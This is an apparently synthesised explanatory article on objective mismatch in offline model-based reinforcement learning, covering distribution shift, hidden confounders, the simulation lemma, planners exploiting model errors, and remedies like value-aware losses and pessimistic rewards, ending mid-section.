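# Distribution shift and hidden confounders as causes of objective mismatch in offline model-based reinforcement learning

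## What are offline model-based reinforcement learning, objective mismatch and hidden confounding?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with sequences of decisions. An agent (a program, or a robot controlled by one) observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The situation then changes and the cycle repeats. The goal is to learn a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the total reward over the whole sequence. In the textbook version, the agent learns this rule by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner instead has a fixed log of decisions that someone or something else made, and cannot add to it. In model-based reinforcement learning, the learner first fits a model that predicts what each action leads to, then uses the model to choose actions.

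Offline and model-based reinforcement learning combine well because an offline learner cannot interact with the environment and can use a model in its place. But a model that is accurate on the logged data does not guarantee good decisions. The log may contain too few examples of the actions the learner ends up choosing, or the model may rely on a correlation that does not hold outside the log. Whoever made the logged decisions may also have acted on information missing from the log. In that case, the model can predict the logged data perfectly and still be wrong about what an action does.

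### States, policies and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition function P(s'|s,a) gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, knowing the earlier history would not improve this prediction. This strong requirement holds only if the state contains everything relevant, and much of the trouble with hidden confounders comes from recorded states that leave out relevant information.

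A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the return of that trajectory is its discounted total reward:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. For the best possible policy, the two satisfy the Bellman equations:

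$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

An agent with this Q would take the action with the highest Q in each state. In the equation, an action affects everything after the immediate reward only through the transition function, so an error in that function spreads to the values of many states.

Some papers drop the discount and add up rewards over a fixed number of steps instead. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) do this in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* and score a learned policy by its suboptimality gap, the expected return of the best policy minus that of the learned one.

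### From a log to a policy

Offline model-based reinforcement learning starts from a log of records (s, a, r, s'), each containing a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The rule that chose the logged actions is called the behaviour policy. It may be a doctor's judgement, the habits of human drivers, an old controller or a mixture, and the learner often does not know it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reasons for learning from a log. A hospital cannot run new experiments on past patients, and a self-driving company cannot send out a possibly unsafe controller just to gather better data.

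Next the learner fits a dynamics model $\hat{P}$ to the log D, usually by maximum likelihood:

$$\max_{\hat{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim D}\left[\log \hat{P}(s'|s,a)\right]$$

The learner adjusts the model to give the observed next states as high a probability as possible. Each logged transition counts equally, regardless of how much it matters for later decisions. The resulting model is also called a "world model". Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) observe in *World Models* that the wider AI literature now uses this term for general-purpose simulators, while in model-based reinforcement learning it often still means just a learned transition function and a reward predictor.

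The learner then uses the model to plan. It can search over sequences of actions by simulating where each would lead, or it can train a policy on simulated experience, much as an online agent trains on real experience. The last step is deployment, when the new policy is first run in the real environment.

Online model-based methods repeat these steps in a loop, so when the policy enters a region where the model is wrong, it collects data there that can correct the error at the next fit. Offline methods can't collect this new data. Wei and colleagues point out that the model typically stays fixed after its initial training, so designers need another way to keep the policy from exploiting the model's mistakes.

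### Objective mismatch and the two shifts

The model is trained to predict accurately, but the user of the policy wants high return. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this gap in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They use the term for optimising one quantity, here the likelihood of one-step predictions, in the hope of improving another, here performance on a control task, even though the two are often uncorrelated. A model can be good enough for a task without being accurate everywhere, but it can also be accurate overall and still fail in the few places that the task depends on.

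*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes the same loose connection between model accuracy and policy performance in terms of the agent's behavior. An agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model errs, or it may act in ways that never expose a bad model's errors. The first case is more worrying for planning, because an error that inflates a prediction looks the same as a good opportunity.

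*BECAUSE* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a causal representation method of the same name, attributes objective mismatch to two distribution shifts, meaning differences between the conditions behind the data and the conditions in which the learned policy acts. The first is from the behaviour policy to the learned policy. If the logs come from cautious drivers and the planner selects overtaking manoeuvres, it relies on predictions about overtaking that the logs barely support. The second is from the data-collection environment to the deployment environment, as when a robot trains in a tidy laboratory and works in a crowded warehouse.

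This account is compatible with that of Lambert and colleagues. If a model were exactly right about every action in every state, the difference in objectives would be harmless. Real models have errors, and the two shifts help determine whether the policy encounters them.

### A doctor's unrecorded reasons

Hidden confounding differs from both shifts and can occur even when the environment stays the same and the logs contain plenty of every action. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses the example of historical medical records that contain some characteristics of each patient, the treatment the doctor chose and the outcome. The doctor also relied on the severity of the symptoms, early warning signs and clinical intuition, none of which were recorded. The symptoms and warning signs influenced the treatment and also bear on the patient's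 outcome.

Suppose the doctor gives the strongest drug only to the patients who look worst. In the records, that drug will then be associated with bad outcomes. A model fitted to the records will correctly predict that patients on the drug do badly, but a planner that treats the bad outcomes as an effect of the drug will avoid it, perhaps wrongly.

Such gaps in the record are common. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) note in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that clinicians act on what they see and on conversations with patients, little of which reaches the electronic record in coded form. In sepsis care, for example, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the sepsis diagnosis, and therefore antibiotics, and can also complicate the illness itself.

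Describing the problem precisely takes some notation, most of it due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines a structural causal model as having four parts: background variables from outside the model, variables inside it, a function for each inside variable that computes its value from other variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The causal graph shows only which inside variables depend directly on which others. Each inside variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one to another if the first is an input to the second's function. If we include the doctor's signs as a node, arrows run from the signs to the treatment, from the signs to recovery, and from the treatment to recovery.

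An intervention, written do(a), replaces the function for the action with the fixed value a and leaves every other function unchanged. In the doctor's graph, it deletes the arrow from the signs to the treatment. So P(recovery | treatment) is the recovery rate among patients who got the treatment, and P(recovery | do(treatment)) is what the rate would be if all patients got it regardless of the signs.

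Wang, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data*, define a confounder as a common cause of two variables. A confounder is hidden when the log omits it. In their medical example, a doctor prescribes a medicine because of a patient's loss of appetite, which the record omits. Appetite loss may also lead to weight loss, so it is unclear from the records whether the medicine makes patients thinner.

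Bareinboim and colleagues work through a clinic in numbers. The hidden variable is the patient's age, on a scale that runs evenly from 0 to 1, which privacy rules keep from the learner. The physicians give one treatment (call it A) to patients of 0.8 and above, and another (B) to everyone else. A patient on A recovers if younger than 0.4. A patient on B recovers only if younger than 0.4 − Δ, so A is the better treatment whenever Δ is positive. Taking Δ = 0.1 gives these rates:

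| Treatment | Recovery among logged patients on it | Recovery if every patient took it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 40% |
| B | 37.5% | 30% |

Treatment A is better, but its recovery rate in the log is 0%, compared with 37.5% for the other treatment. The rate is 0% because only the oldest patients get A, and they do not recover on either treatment. A larger log would show the same two rates, and a model that predicts them fits the data correctly.

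In a sequential problem, the same contrast applies to the next state. The observational transition P(s'|s,a) is the distribution of next states among logged cases in which someone took action a. The interventional transition P(s'|s,do(a)) is the distribution when the learner sets the action to a. Maximum likelihood training estimates the observational transition, but planning requires the interventional one because the learned policy will choose actions without seeing the doctor's signs.

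A Markov decision process has no hidden variables, so the two coincide and its definition needs only one symbol for both. Most offline methods also assume no hidden variables. According to *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), they almost universally require the log to contain everything that went into past decisions. Namkoong and colleagues call this assumption standard, "albeit often overlooked and unstated".

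### Three problems with different cures

Three separate things can therefore go wrong with an accurate-looking model.

- **Poor coverage.** The log contains few or no examples of the states and actions that the learned policy would visit. The cure is data on those states and actions. Failing that, the learner can practise pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of actions whose consequences the data leave uncertain.
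- **Spurious correlation among recorded variables.** Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, give the example of a self-driving car whose training data show heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness does not cause traffic, and a policy that depends on the link can fail when a special event fills the roads after dark. The cure is data in which the correlation breaks, or a model that predicts each variable only from its actual causes.
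- **Hidden confounding.** An unrecorded variable influenced both the logged action and its outcome, as the doctor's signs did. The cure is to record that variable or to let the learner set the actions in an experiment. Where neither is possible, the learner needs extra assumptions and usually extra measurements, such as recorded stand-ins for the missing variable.

Coverage and confounding are separate problems, but they are easy to confuse because both concern how the behaviour policy chose its actions. A footnote in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) describes the absence of hidden confounders as "orthogonal" to action coverage. In the clinic example, a fifth of the patients received A and the rest received B, so counting treatments reveals no coverage gap. If the clinic released the patients' ages, the confounding would disappear but a coverage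 problem would appear, because no patient younger than 0.8 received A and the log therefore has no evidence of how A works for them.

Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, make similar distinctions and use a different method for each difficulty. They use pessimism for limited coverage, and instrumental and proxy variables (recorded quantities that carry indirect information about a confounder's influence) for hidden confounding. For differences between environments, they use transportability theory, which gives rules for carrying causal knowledge from one setting to another. They list environment shift instead of spurious correlation, but the two are closely related because a spurious correlation often does little damage until the environment changes.

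The field uses these terms much more loosely, and applies "confounder" to all three problems. A variable is a hidden confounder if it is missing from the log and influenced both the logged action and the outcome.

Ding and colleagues call the common cause of brightness and traffic a confounder, although in their formulation the policy sets the action regardless of it. They add that such variables are sometimes observed but ignored. Lin and colleagues use the word even more broadly. They attribute objective mismatch to "underlying confounders" in the data, and divide these into one that links states to actions through the behaviour policy and one that belongs to the environment's transitions. This division follows their two shifts, so others would call part of this confounding poor coverage. It leaves open whether their method also handles a case like the doctor's.

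*Bad Habits* (Suau et al., 2023) introduced the term "policy confounding" for correlations among observed variables that an agent's own policy creates by always following the same paths. Unlike hidden confounding, it does not require an unrecorded variable.

The term "spurious correlation" has the same problem. Jin and colleagues use it for an effect of poor coverage alone, in which an action logged only once, with a lucky reward, looks better than it is and misleads the learned policy. Their theory assumes that, given the recorded state and action, logged rewards and next states follow the environment's own distribution, which rules out the doctor's case.

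## How can a model predict well and still produce a poor policy?

An accurate model can lead to a poor policy even when no hidden confounder affects the logged data. Training averages the model's errors over the states and actions in the log, but a policy's return depends on the errors in the states it visits and the actions it takes there.

### Two actions and two models

Take a single decision between two actions, each of which either succeeds or fails. Action A succeeds 60% of the time and action B 30%. The behaviour policy nearly always chose A, so A fills 99% of the log. Two models estimate the success rates:

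| | True rate | Share of log | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 60% | 99% | 61% | 57% |
| Action B | 30% | 1% | 80% | 33% |
| Average absolute error over the log | | | 0.0149 | 0.0300 |
| Action with the higher estimate | | | B | A |

Model 1's average error is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0149. Model 2's is 0.03, because it is off by 0.03 on both actions. Choosing the model with the lower average error therefore selects Model 1, but a planner using Model 1 picks B and succeeds half as often as it could. Model 1 is wrong about B by 50 percentage points, but this adds only 0.005 to its average error because B is rare in the log.

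The ranking depends on how we measure error. Squared error and log-likelihood give more weight to a single large error, and with these numbers both rank Model 2 higher. But if B made up 0.1% of the log instead of 1%, Model 1 would score better on those measures too. A large error on an action adds little to the training loss if the action is rare enough in the log.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds the difference between a policy's value in the learned model and its value in the real environment. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) traces the lemma to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh.

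The argument is short. Fix a policy π, assume the reward function is known, and write $\hat{V}$ for the policy's value under the model $\hat{P}$ and V for its value under the true transition function P. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives:

$$\hat{V}(s) - V(s) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{s'} \big(\hat{P} - P\big)(s'|s,a)\, \hat{V}(s') + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\big(\hat{V}(s') - V(s')\big)\right]$$

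The sum containing $\hat{P} - P$ is the model's error at this step, weighted by the value of the states it gets wrong. The other sum is the same difference in values one step later. Substituting the equation into itself again and again leaves a discounted total of one-step errors along the path that the policy takes. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) adds up these errors along trajectories in the real environment. Swapping the roles of P and $\hat{P}$ gives a version that follows trajectories in the model instead, which *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states for rewards between 0 and 1:

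$$\big|\hat{V}^{\pi} - V^{\pi}\big| \le \frac{2\gamma\, \varepsilon_{\pi}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\pi}$ is the average one-step error over the state-action pairs that π visits in the model. The error for each pair is the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. For an action that either succeeds or fails, this is the absolute difference between the predicted and true success rates, as in the table.

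Both versions average the error over what π visits, not over the distribution of the log. In the A/B example, the policy "always choose B" has an error of 0.50 under Model 1 and 0.03 under Model 2. Model 1's error under the behaviour policy is 0.0149, so it would predict that policy's own results well, but those can be estimated from the log without a model.

The lemma can be stated without the policy's own distribution, but the alternatives have drawbacks. The original version uses the largest error over all states and actions. This covers every policy, but Luo and colleagues note that a small largest error is hard to achieve, or even to assess, in practice. They also give a version that uses the average error over the log, which training minimizes, and adds a penalty for how far π departs from the behaviour policy. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how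 different two distributions are. In the example, this divergence is about 0.01 for "always A" and 4.6 for "always B". A low training loss is therefore good evidence about policies that resemble the behaviour policy, and weaker evidence about policies that differ more from it.

### How small errors compound

The factor 1/(1−γ)² in the bound comes from running the model for many steps. 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter, or 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. It enters once because the model can make an error at each of those steps, and again because an error can affect the predictions at all the steps after it.

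Suppose each simulated step has a 0.1% chance of causing an error that the simulation never recovers from, after which the predicted reward is off by one unit at every later step. The total reward is then off by about 5 units on average in a 100-step simulation and about 19 in a 200-step simulation, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the error. According to Luo and colleagues, this growth in error is why some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time.

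The per-step error may also grow as the simulation goes on, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Lambert and colleagues warn that a long simulation can drift into states that no reasonable trajectory would contain. The log has no examples of such states, so the training data did not constrain the model's predictions there.

The bound describes the worst case and is often too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and an average total variation of 0.01, the bound is 198, although no policy can earn more than 100. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a tighter bound and shows that the original is especially loose for large errors and for discount factors near 1. In many real systems, errors also do less damage than in the worst case. For example, if a model misplaces a ball that is rolling to the bottom of a bowl, the error shrinks because the ball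 ends up at the bottom either way.

### Why planning finds the model's mistakes

Compounding model errors would be a problem even for a policy chosen at random. Planning adds a second problem because it selects the policy with the highest predicted return, and so favours policies whose returns the model overestimates.

Model 1's estimate for B could be bad luck. In a log of 500 decisions, B appears five times, and four successes give an estimate of 80%. If B's true success rate is 30%, the chance of four or more successes is only about 3%. But planners compare many options. With 20 rare actions like B, each logged five times, the chance that at least one looks that good is about 46%, and the planner will pick it. The choice can therefore be bad even when most of the estimates are reasonable.

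This selection of the model's mistakes is called model exploitation. A standard decomposition shows how it costs return. Let J be a policy's true expected return and $\hat{J}$ its expected return in the model, with π* the best policy and $\hat{\pi}$ the one that maximizes $\hat{J}$. Since $\hat{J}(\hat{\pi})$ is at least as large as $\hat{J}(\pi^*)$, the suboptimality gap satisfies:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat{J}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) - J(\hat{\pi})\big]$$

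The planner loses return only if the model underrates the best policy or overrates the chosen one. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, call the amount by which the model overrates the chosen policy the exploitability gap. The gap is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 for Model 1 and 0.57 − 0.60 = −0.03 for Model 2, so the planner does slightly better than Model 2 predicted.

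*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the second performs better in the true environment. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large, for instance when it includes every slight variation of some randomized policy. It also derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out exploitation under a relaxed version of the definition. An exploitable model need not lead to a poor policy, because the reversed pair might be two nearly equal policies, or two bad ones that no planner would choose.

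Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often planners run into such errors in latent world models, which predict a compact numerical description of the next image instead of its pixels. Their main planner, the cross-entropy method (CEM), samples 300 action sequences, simulates them in the model, keeps the 30 predicted to end closest to the goal, and samples new sequences near those. After every round, they ran the current plan in the real simulator. On a navigation task called Wall, the plan's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted distance to the goal kept falling throughout, so the plans appeared to improve even after the success rate began to drop.

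Seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner ended up failing on 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved in an earlier round. The other six failed on at most 8%, so exploitation is common in these systems but far from universal. The Wall task is an extreme case, partly because its training data contain position labels that disagree with the images. The failures were hard to detect from inside the model. On Wall, the predicted cost was no better than chance at distinguishing plans that had stopped working from plans that still worked. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped on Wall but left the failure rate at 16% on a cube-moving task, where the failing plans combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

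A bad plan can also have causes outside the dynamics model. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares four checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training) and finds that their ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of their ranking by success on long tasks. It attributes this to the planner's measure of distance to the goal. Beyond a certain distance, moving away from the goal could lower the cost that the planner was minimizing. The model's simulations were still informative at 75 steps, three times as far ahead as the planner used them. Four checkpoints are a small sample, but the study shows that a low correlation between accuracy and success can have causes outside the model.

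### Accuracy about the wrong things

A standard training loss also gives equal weight to every part of the state. If a robot's camera is pointed at a cup in front of a window, the leaves moving outside may fill thousands of pixels and the cup's handle a few dozen. A network of limited size can reduce its loss more by predicting the leaves than by predicting the handle.

Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, isolated this effect in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve state variables, six matter for the task, including the agent's position and whether it holds the key, and six are distractions. They built models by adding noise to the true transition function's predictions for chosen variables. Two of these models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The model with noise only on the distractions succeeded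 in 97% of episodes, and the one with noise mostly on the relevant variables succeeded in 37%. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant variables alone.

This result follows partly from the experiment's design. The planner scored predicted states with an exact value function that used only the six relevant variables, so errors in the other six could not affect it. A planner that learned its own value function might be influenced by some of the distractions. The experiment still shows clearly how poorly total error can predict planning success. It also shows that which variables are relevant depends on the task. When the researchers changed the task so that one of the distractions, a colour, determined which of two goals was safe, the success rate of a model with noise on the colour fell from 97% to 82%, although its accuracy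 did not change.

Training a model only on the relevant variables was harder than this suggests. A network that ignored the irrelevant variables had the lowest error on the relevant ones but succeeded only 4% of the time, because its simulations drifted away from its training data. Neither kind of error reliably ranked the seven trained networks.

In one of those experiments, the model was too pessimistic rather than too optimistic. The network was trained on 12,000 random moves in which the agent rarely picked up the key. At the moment of pickup, it predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key", but the simulated door needed 0.5 to open. Every plan through the door therefore failed in the model, and the agent wandered on the near side and never succeeded. In terms of the decomposition above, the model underestimated the best policy. The average error did not reveal this because pickups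 were such a small part of the data.

### The experiments behind the term

Lambert and colleagues ran the first systematic tests of objective mismatch in 2020. They used PETS, an algorithm that trains probabilistic neural networks to predict the next state, then uses them to plan with the cross-entropy method (CEM). They trained 1,000 models for cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 for half-cheetah, where it makes a simulated two-legged robot run. For each model, they compared the average reward over ten trials with the likelihood the model assigned to three kinds of data: expert trajectories, data PETS had collected while learning, and samples from across the whole state space.

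Models that assigned higher likelihood to expert data tended to earn more reward. This trend weakened as the data covered more of the state space, and there was no clear trend on samples from the whole space. This is consistent with the simulation lemma, because expert trajectories are close to what a good policy visits, so accuracy on them is more informative about reward than accuracy across the whole space.

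The researchers then followed cartpole models through training. Reward peaked at a very different point from the lowest validation loss, the error on data held back from training. With probabilistic networks, control got worse late in training while the validation loss kept slowly improving.

The researchers also constructed a failure deliberately. They started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. They then used a search algorithm to adjust the model's last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. Most of the planned actions changed little, but a change around one moment of the trajectory was enough to spoil control. This shows that two models can have almost the same likelihood and earn very different rewards. Because the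 researchers searched for such a model, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

PETS is an online algorithm, but the comparisons used fixed models. In an appendix to the same paper, Lambert and colleagues also tested how missing data affects a fixed model. They took models trained to balance the pole at the centre of the track and used them to balance it elsewhere. Performance dropped as the target moved away from the positions in the training data.

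### Return can collapse while the loss improves

Something similar to the deliberate attack of 2020 can happen in ordinary training. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained world models on 872 episodes of people playing LunarLander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft softly. They used a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which keeps a running summary of what it has observed and predicts how that summary will change. They saved 100 checkpoints during training and tested each by planning with it for 20 episodes.

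In the main run, the average return, smoothed over neighbouring checkpoints, peaked at +153 at epoch 310 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). It collapsed after epoch 380, while the validation loss kept improving. A policy trained entirely inside the model saved at epoch 280 averaged +189.5 on new episodes, matching a policy that had needed about 65 times as many real transitions. Selecting a checkpoint by validation loss alone would have meant keeping a later and much worse one.

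Collapse was common but erratic. Of eight runs that differed only in their random seed, five collapsed. With one seed, and the same data and settings, training collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another. Across several runs, the one with the worst validation loss late in training had by far the best return. On Reacher, a robot-arm task, none of eight runs collapsed.

Smolyanskiy and Shock have withdrawn the claim, made in earlier versions of the paper, that they could predict performance and select good checkpoints without running them in the environment. They had relied on a statistic called the reward observability fraction, and on a composite score built on it. The statistic estimates how much of the information behind the model's reward predictions would show up in the next observations. The original evidence was a correlation of −0.71 with return in a single run. In other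 runs the correlation was as high as +0.79, so the statistic had no consistent relationship to return.

They also tried 108 other summaries of the model and the logged data, and none predicted collapse better than chance after correcting for the number tried. The best candidate had a correlation of 0.82 in the original runs and almost none in 12 new ones. This negative result comes from one game and a few dozen runs, so a better statistic may exist. But it is a serious problem for offline learning, because the learner cannot use the obvious fix of testing every checkpoint in the real environment.

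The evidence that model exploitation caused the collapse is weak. If the planner had been exploiting more of the model's errors, its plans should have had increasingly high predicted returns or strayed further from the training data. Smolyanskiy and Shock found no such difference between healthy and collapsing runs, except in the most severe case, where the predicted return near the ground doubled while the real return fell. The models also predicted a penalty of 7 to 10 points instead of 100 when they simulated a crash 25 steps ahead. This error could mislead a planner, but it was equally present in the healthy runs, so it cannot explain which runs collapsed.

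### When better prediction stops helping

In a less dramatic pattern, prediction accuracy can improve while planning performance stays the same. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, studied this in a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a latent world model that learns by predicting its own compact descriptions, or embeddings, of future images. Because errors in these embeddings have no natural unit, they trained a separate decoder to estimate physical quantities such as positions and angles from the embeddings of real images, then froze it and applied it to the model's predictions.

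In one experiment, a published model was trained for five more epochs on PushT, a task of pushing a block to a target position, with three random seeds. In the first additional epoch, the one-step error fell by 32% and planning success rose from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four, the error fell by another 11%, but success rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Across the 15 checkpoints from the first additional epoch onwards, the correlation between error and success was −0.010.

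To check whether these success rates were too high to improve, Cheung and He looked separately at problems where the block started in a part of the workspace that the training data rarely covered. The original model solved 80% of these problems and 100% of those in well-covered areas. Success on the poorly covered problems rose to 89% after one epoch and then stopped improving, although there was still room. Training more often on the rare positions already in the data made no detectable difference to planning either.

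The relationship between prediction error and planning success also varied between tasks. On TwoRoom, a navigation task, further training cut the error by 93%, while planning success fell by 0.7 points, well within the noise. On PushT, a 40% cut in error came with a 4.9-point gain in planning success.

The most natural reading of these results is that a large improvement in a poor model's accuracy helps, but beyond some point one-step error is no longer useful for choosing a checkpoint. The researchers did not test why. If we include the original checkpoint, the correlation on PushT becomes −0.88, almost entirely because of that first epoch. The later training could also have had a modest benefit that went unnoticed, because each evaluation used 50 problems and could not resolve differences smaller than about 4 to 7 points. When the researchers changed only the random seed of the evaluation,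 success on a cube-moving task ranged from 58% to 84%. Many reported improvements in planning are smaller than that and come from a single run.

### What researchers usually measure

Yu and colleagues surveyed recent work on world models for robots and other embodied agents and found that tests for objective mismatch are not routine, even though the problem is old. They sorted the evidence in each paper into eight levels, from whether the predicted video looks realistic to whether using the model leads to better decisions. In about forty papers that most plausibly claim a use in decision-making, the two most common kinds of evidence were how well predictions match logged futures and how often the final policy succeeds. The match to logged futures has the same weakness as Model 1's score, because it measures error under the behaviour policy. The final policy's success rate is more relevant,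 but it also depends on the planner, the reward function and everything else in the system.

Only about a dozen papers checked whether the model ranks policies correctly, and essentially none reported an exploitability gap. Yu and colleagues took these counts from the metrics in their own tables rather than from a full audit, so the numbers may be slightly off. They recommend testing models on policies that differ from those that generated the data, including policies optimized inside the model.

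They also note that one can generally answer such questions from logs alone only if the logs have adequate coverage and there is no hidden confounder. Everything above assumed there was none.

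## Which remedies do without causal reasoning, and what do they leave unsolved?

Most remedies for objective mismatch do not use causal reasoning. Some change the training loss so that the model's errors fall where they matter least, some train the model and the policy on a single objective, and some lower the predicted reward wherever the model may be wrong. Each helps with some of the failures described so far, but all learn from logged transitions and assume that these transitions show the effects of actions.

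### Weighting errors by their effect on value

A robot that has to pick up a cup loses nothing if its model mispredicts the leaves outside the window. Value-aware model learning (VAML), which Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017, builds this idea into the loss. Wei and colleagues write it as:

$$\min_{\hat{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim D} \; \max_{V} \left| V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s'' \sim \hat{P}(\cdot|s,a)}\left[V(s'')\right] \right|^2$$

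The loss compares the value of the logged next state with the average value of the next states that the model predicts. If leaves have no effect on value, mispredicting them does not increase the loss. The value function V isn't available in advance, because the learner uses the model to compute it, so the loss uses whichever V in a chosen set makes the error largest. A later version, IterVAML, uses the current estimate of V instead and alternates between updating the model and the estimate. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this dependence on an unknown value function as the main problem with the approach.

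Value-aware losses can also give a wrong model the best score. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that a family of these losses, including IterVAML and the loss behind MuZero, is uncalibrated in this way when the losses are estimated from samples and the model's outcomes are random.

For example, suppose the next state is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the loss compares one real sample with one simulated sample. The correct model has an average squared error of 0.5, because the two samples differ half the time. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.5 has an error of only 0.25. Averaging over many simulated samples, as the formula above does, removes this advantage.

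Even a well-estimated value-aware loss does not solve poor coverage, because it averages over the log. In the earlier example with actions A and B, if success is worth 1 and failure 0, the value-aware loss is the squared error in the success rate plus a constant. Model 1 therefore still has the lower loss when B is rare enough in the log.

Another group of methods in the survey by Wei and colleagues changes how the model's error is averaged. AMPL (2022), for example, weights each logged transition by how much more often the current policy visits that state and action than the behaviour policy did. When B makes up 1% of the log, the weight for the policy "always B" is 100 on B and 0 on A. Model 1's weighted error is then 0.50 and Model 2's is 0.03, which ranks them correctly. But a log of 500 decisions has only five examples of B, so the weighted estimate is noisy. If the log has no examples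 of B, reweighting can't estimate the error on B.

### One objective for the model and the policy

Eysenbach and colleagues proposed training the model and the policy together on a lower bound on the true return. For positive rewards, their method, Mismatched No More, uses this bound:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P},\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \tilde{r}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

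$$\tilde{r} = (1-\gamma)\log r(s_t,a_t) + \log\frac{P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}{\hat{P}(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the return in the real environment. The right side is an average over simulated trajectories of a modified reward, whose middle term penalizes transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality. The bound follows from rewriting the real average as a simulated average weighted by the ratio of real to simulated probabilities, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The bound holds for any model and policy, so changing either one to raise the bound also raises the guaranteed return.

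The best model under this objective is inaccurate by design. For example, if an action earns a reward of 9 or 1 with equal probability, its true average reward is 5. Without discounting, an accurate model gives a lower bound of 3 on that average, while a model that assigns 90% probability to the reward of 9 gives a bound of exactly 5. With the original reward, this optimistic model would predict an average of 8.2, but the penalty term cancels the excess. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the optimism can speed up learning by drawing the policy towards promising outcomes.

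The real transition probabilities in the penalty are unknown, so the method trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from simulated ones and computes the ratio from its output. The guarantee holds only if this classifier is optimal. The algorithm was designed for online learning and occasionally collects new experience from the environment. With a fixed log, the classifier would be trained on real outcomes only for logged states and actions, and would have to extrapolate everywhere else.

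### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Online learners often add a bonus to actions with uncertain results, because trying them produces useful data. An offline learner gets no new data, so *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends pessimism instead. A pessimistic policy may, however, avoid a good action because the data covers it poorly.

Two methods from 2020 established this approach in model-based learning. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the reward with:

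$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

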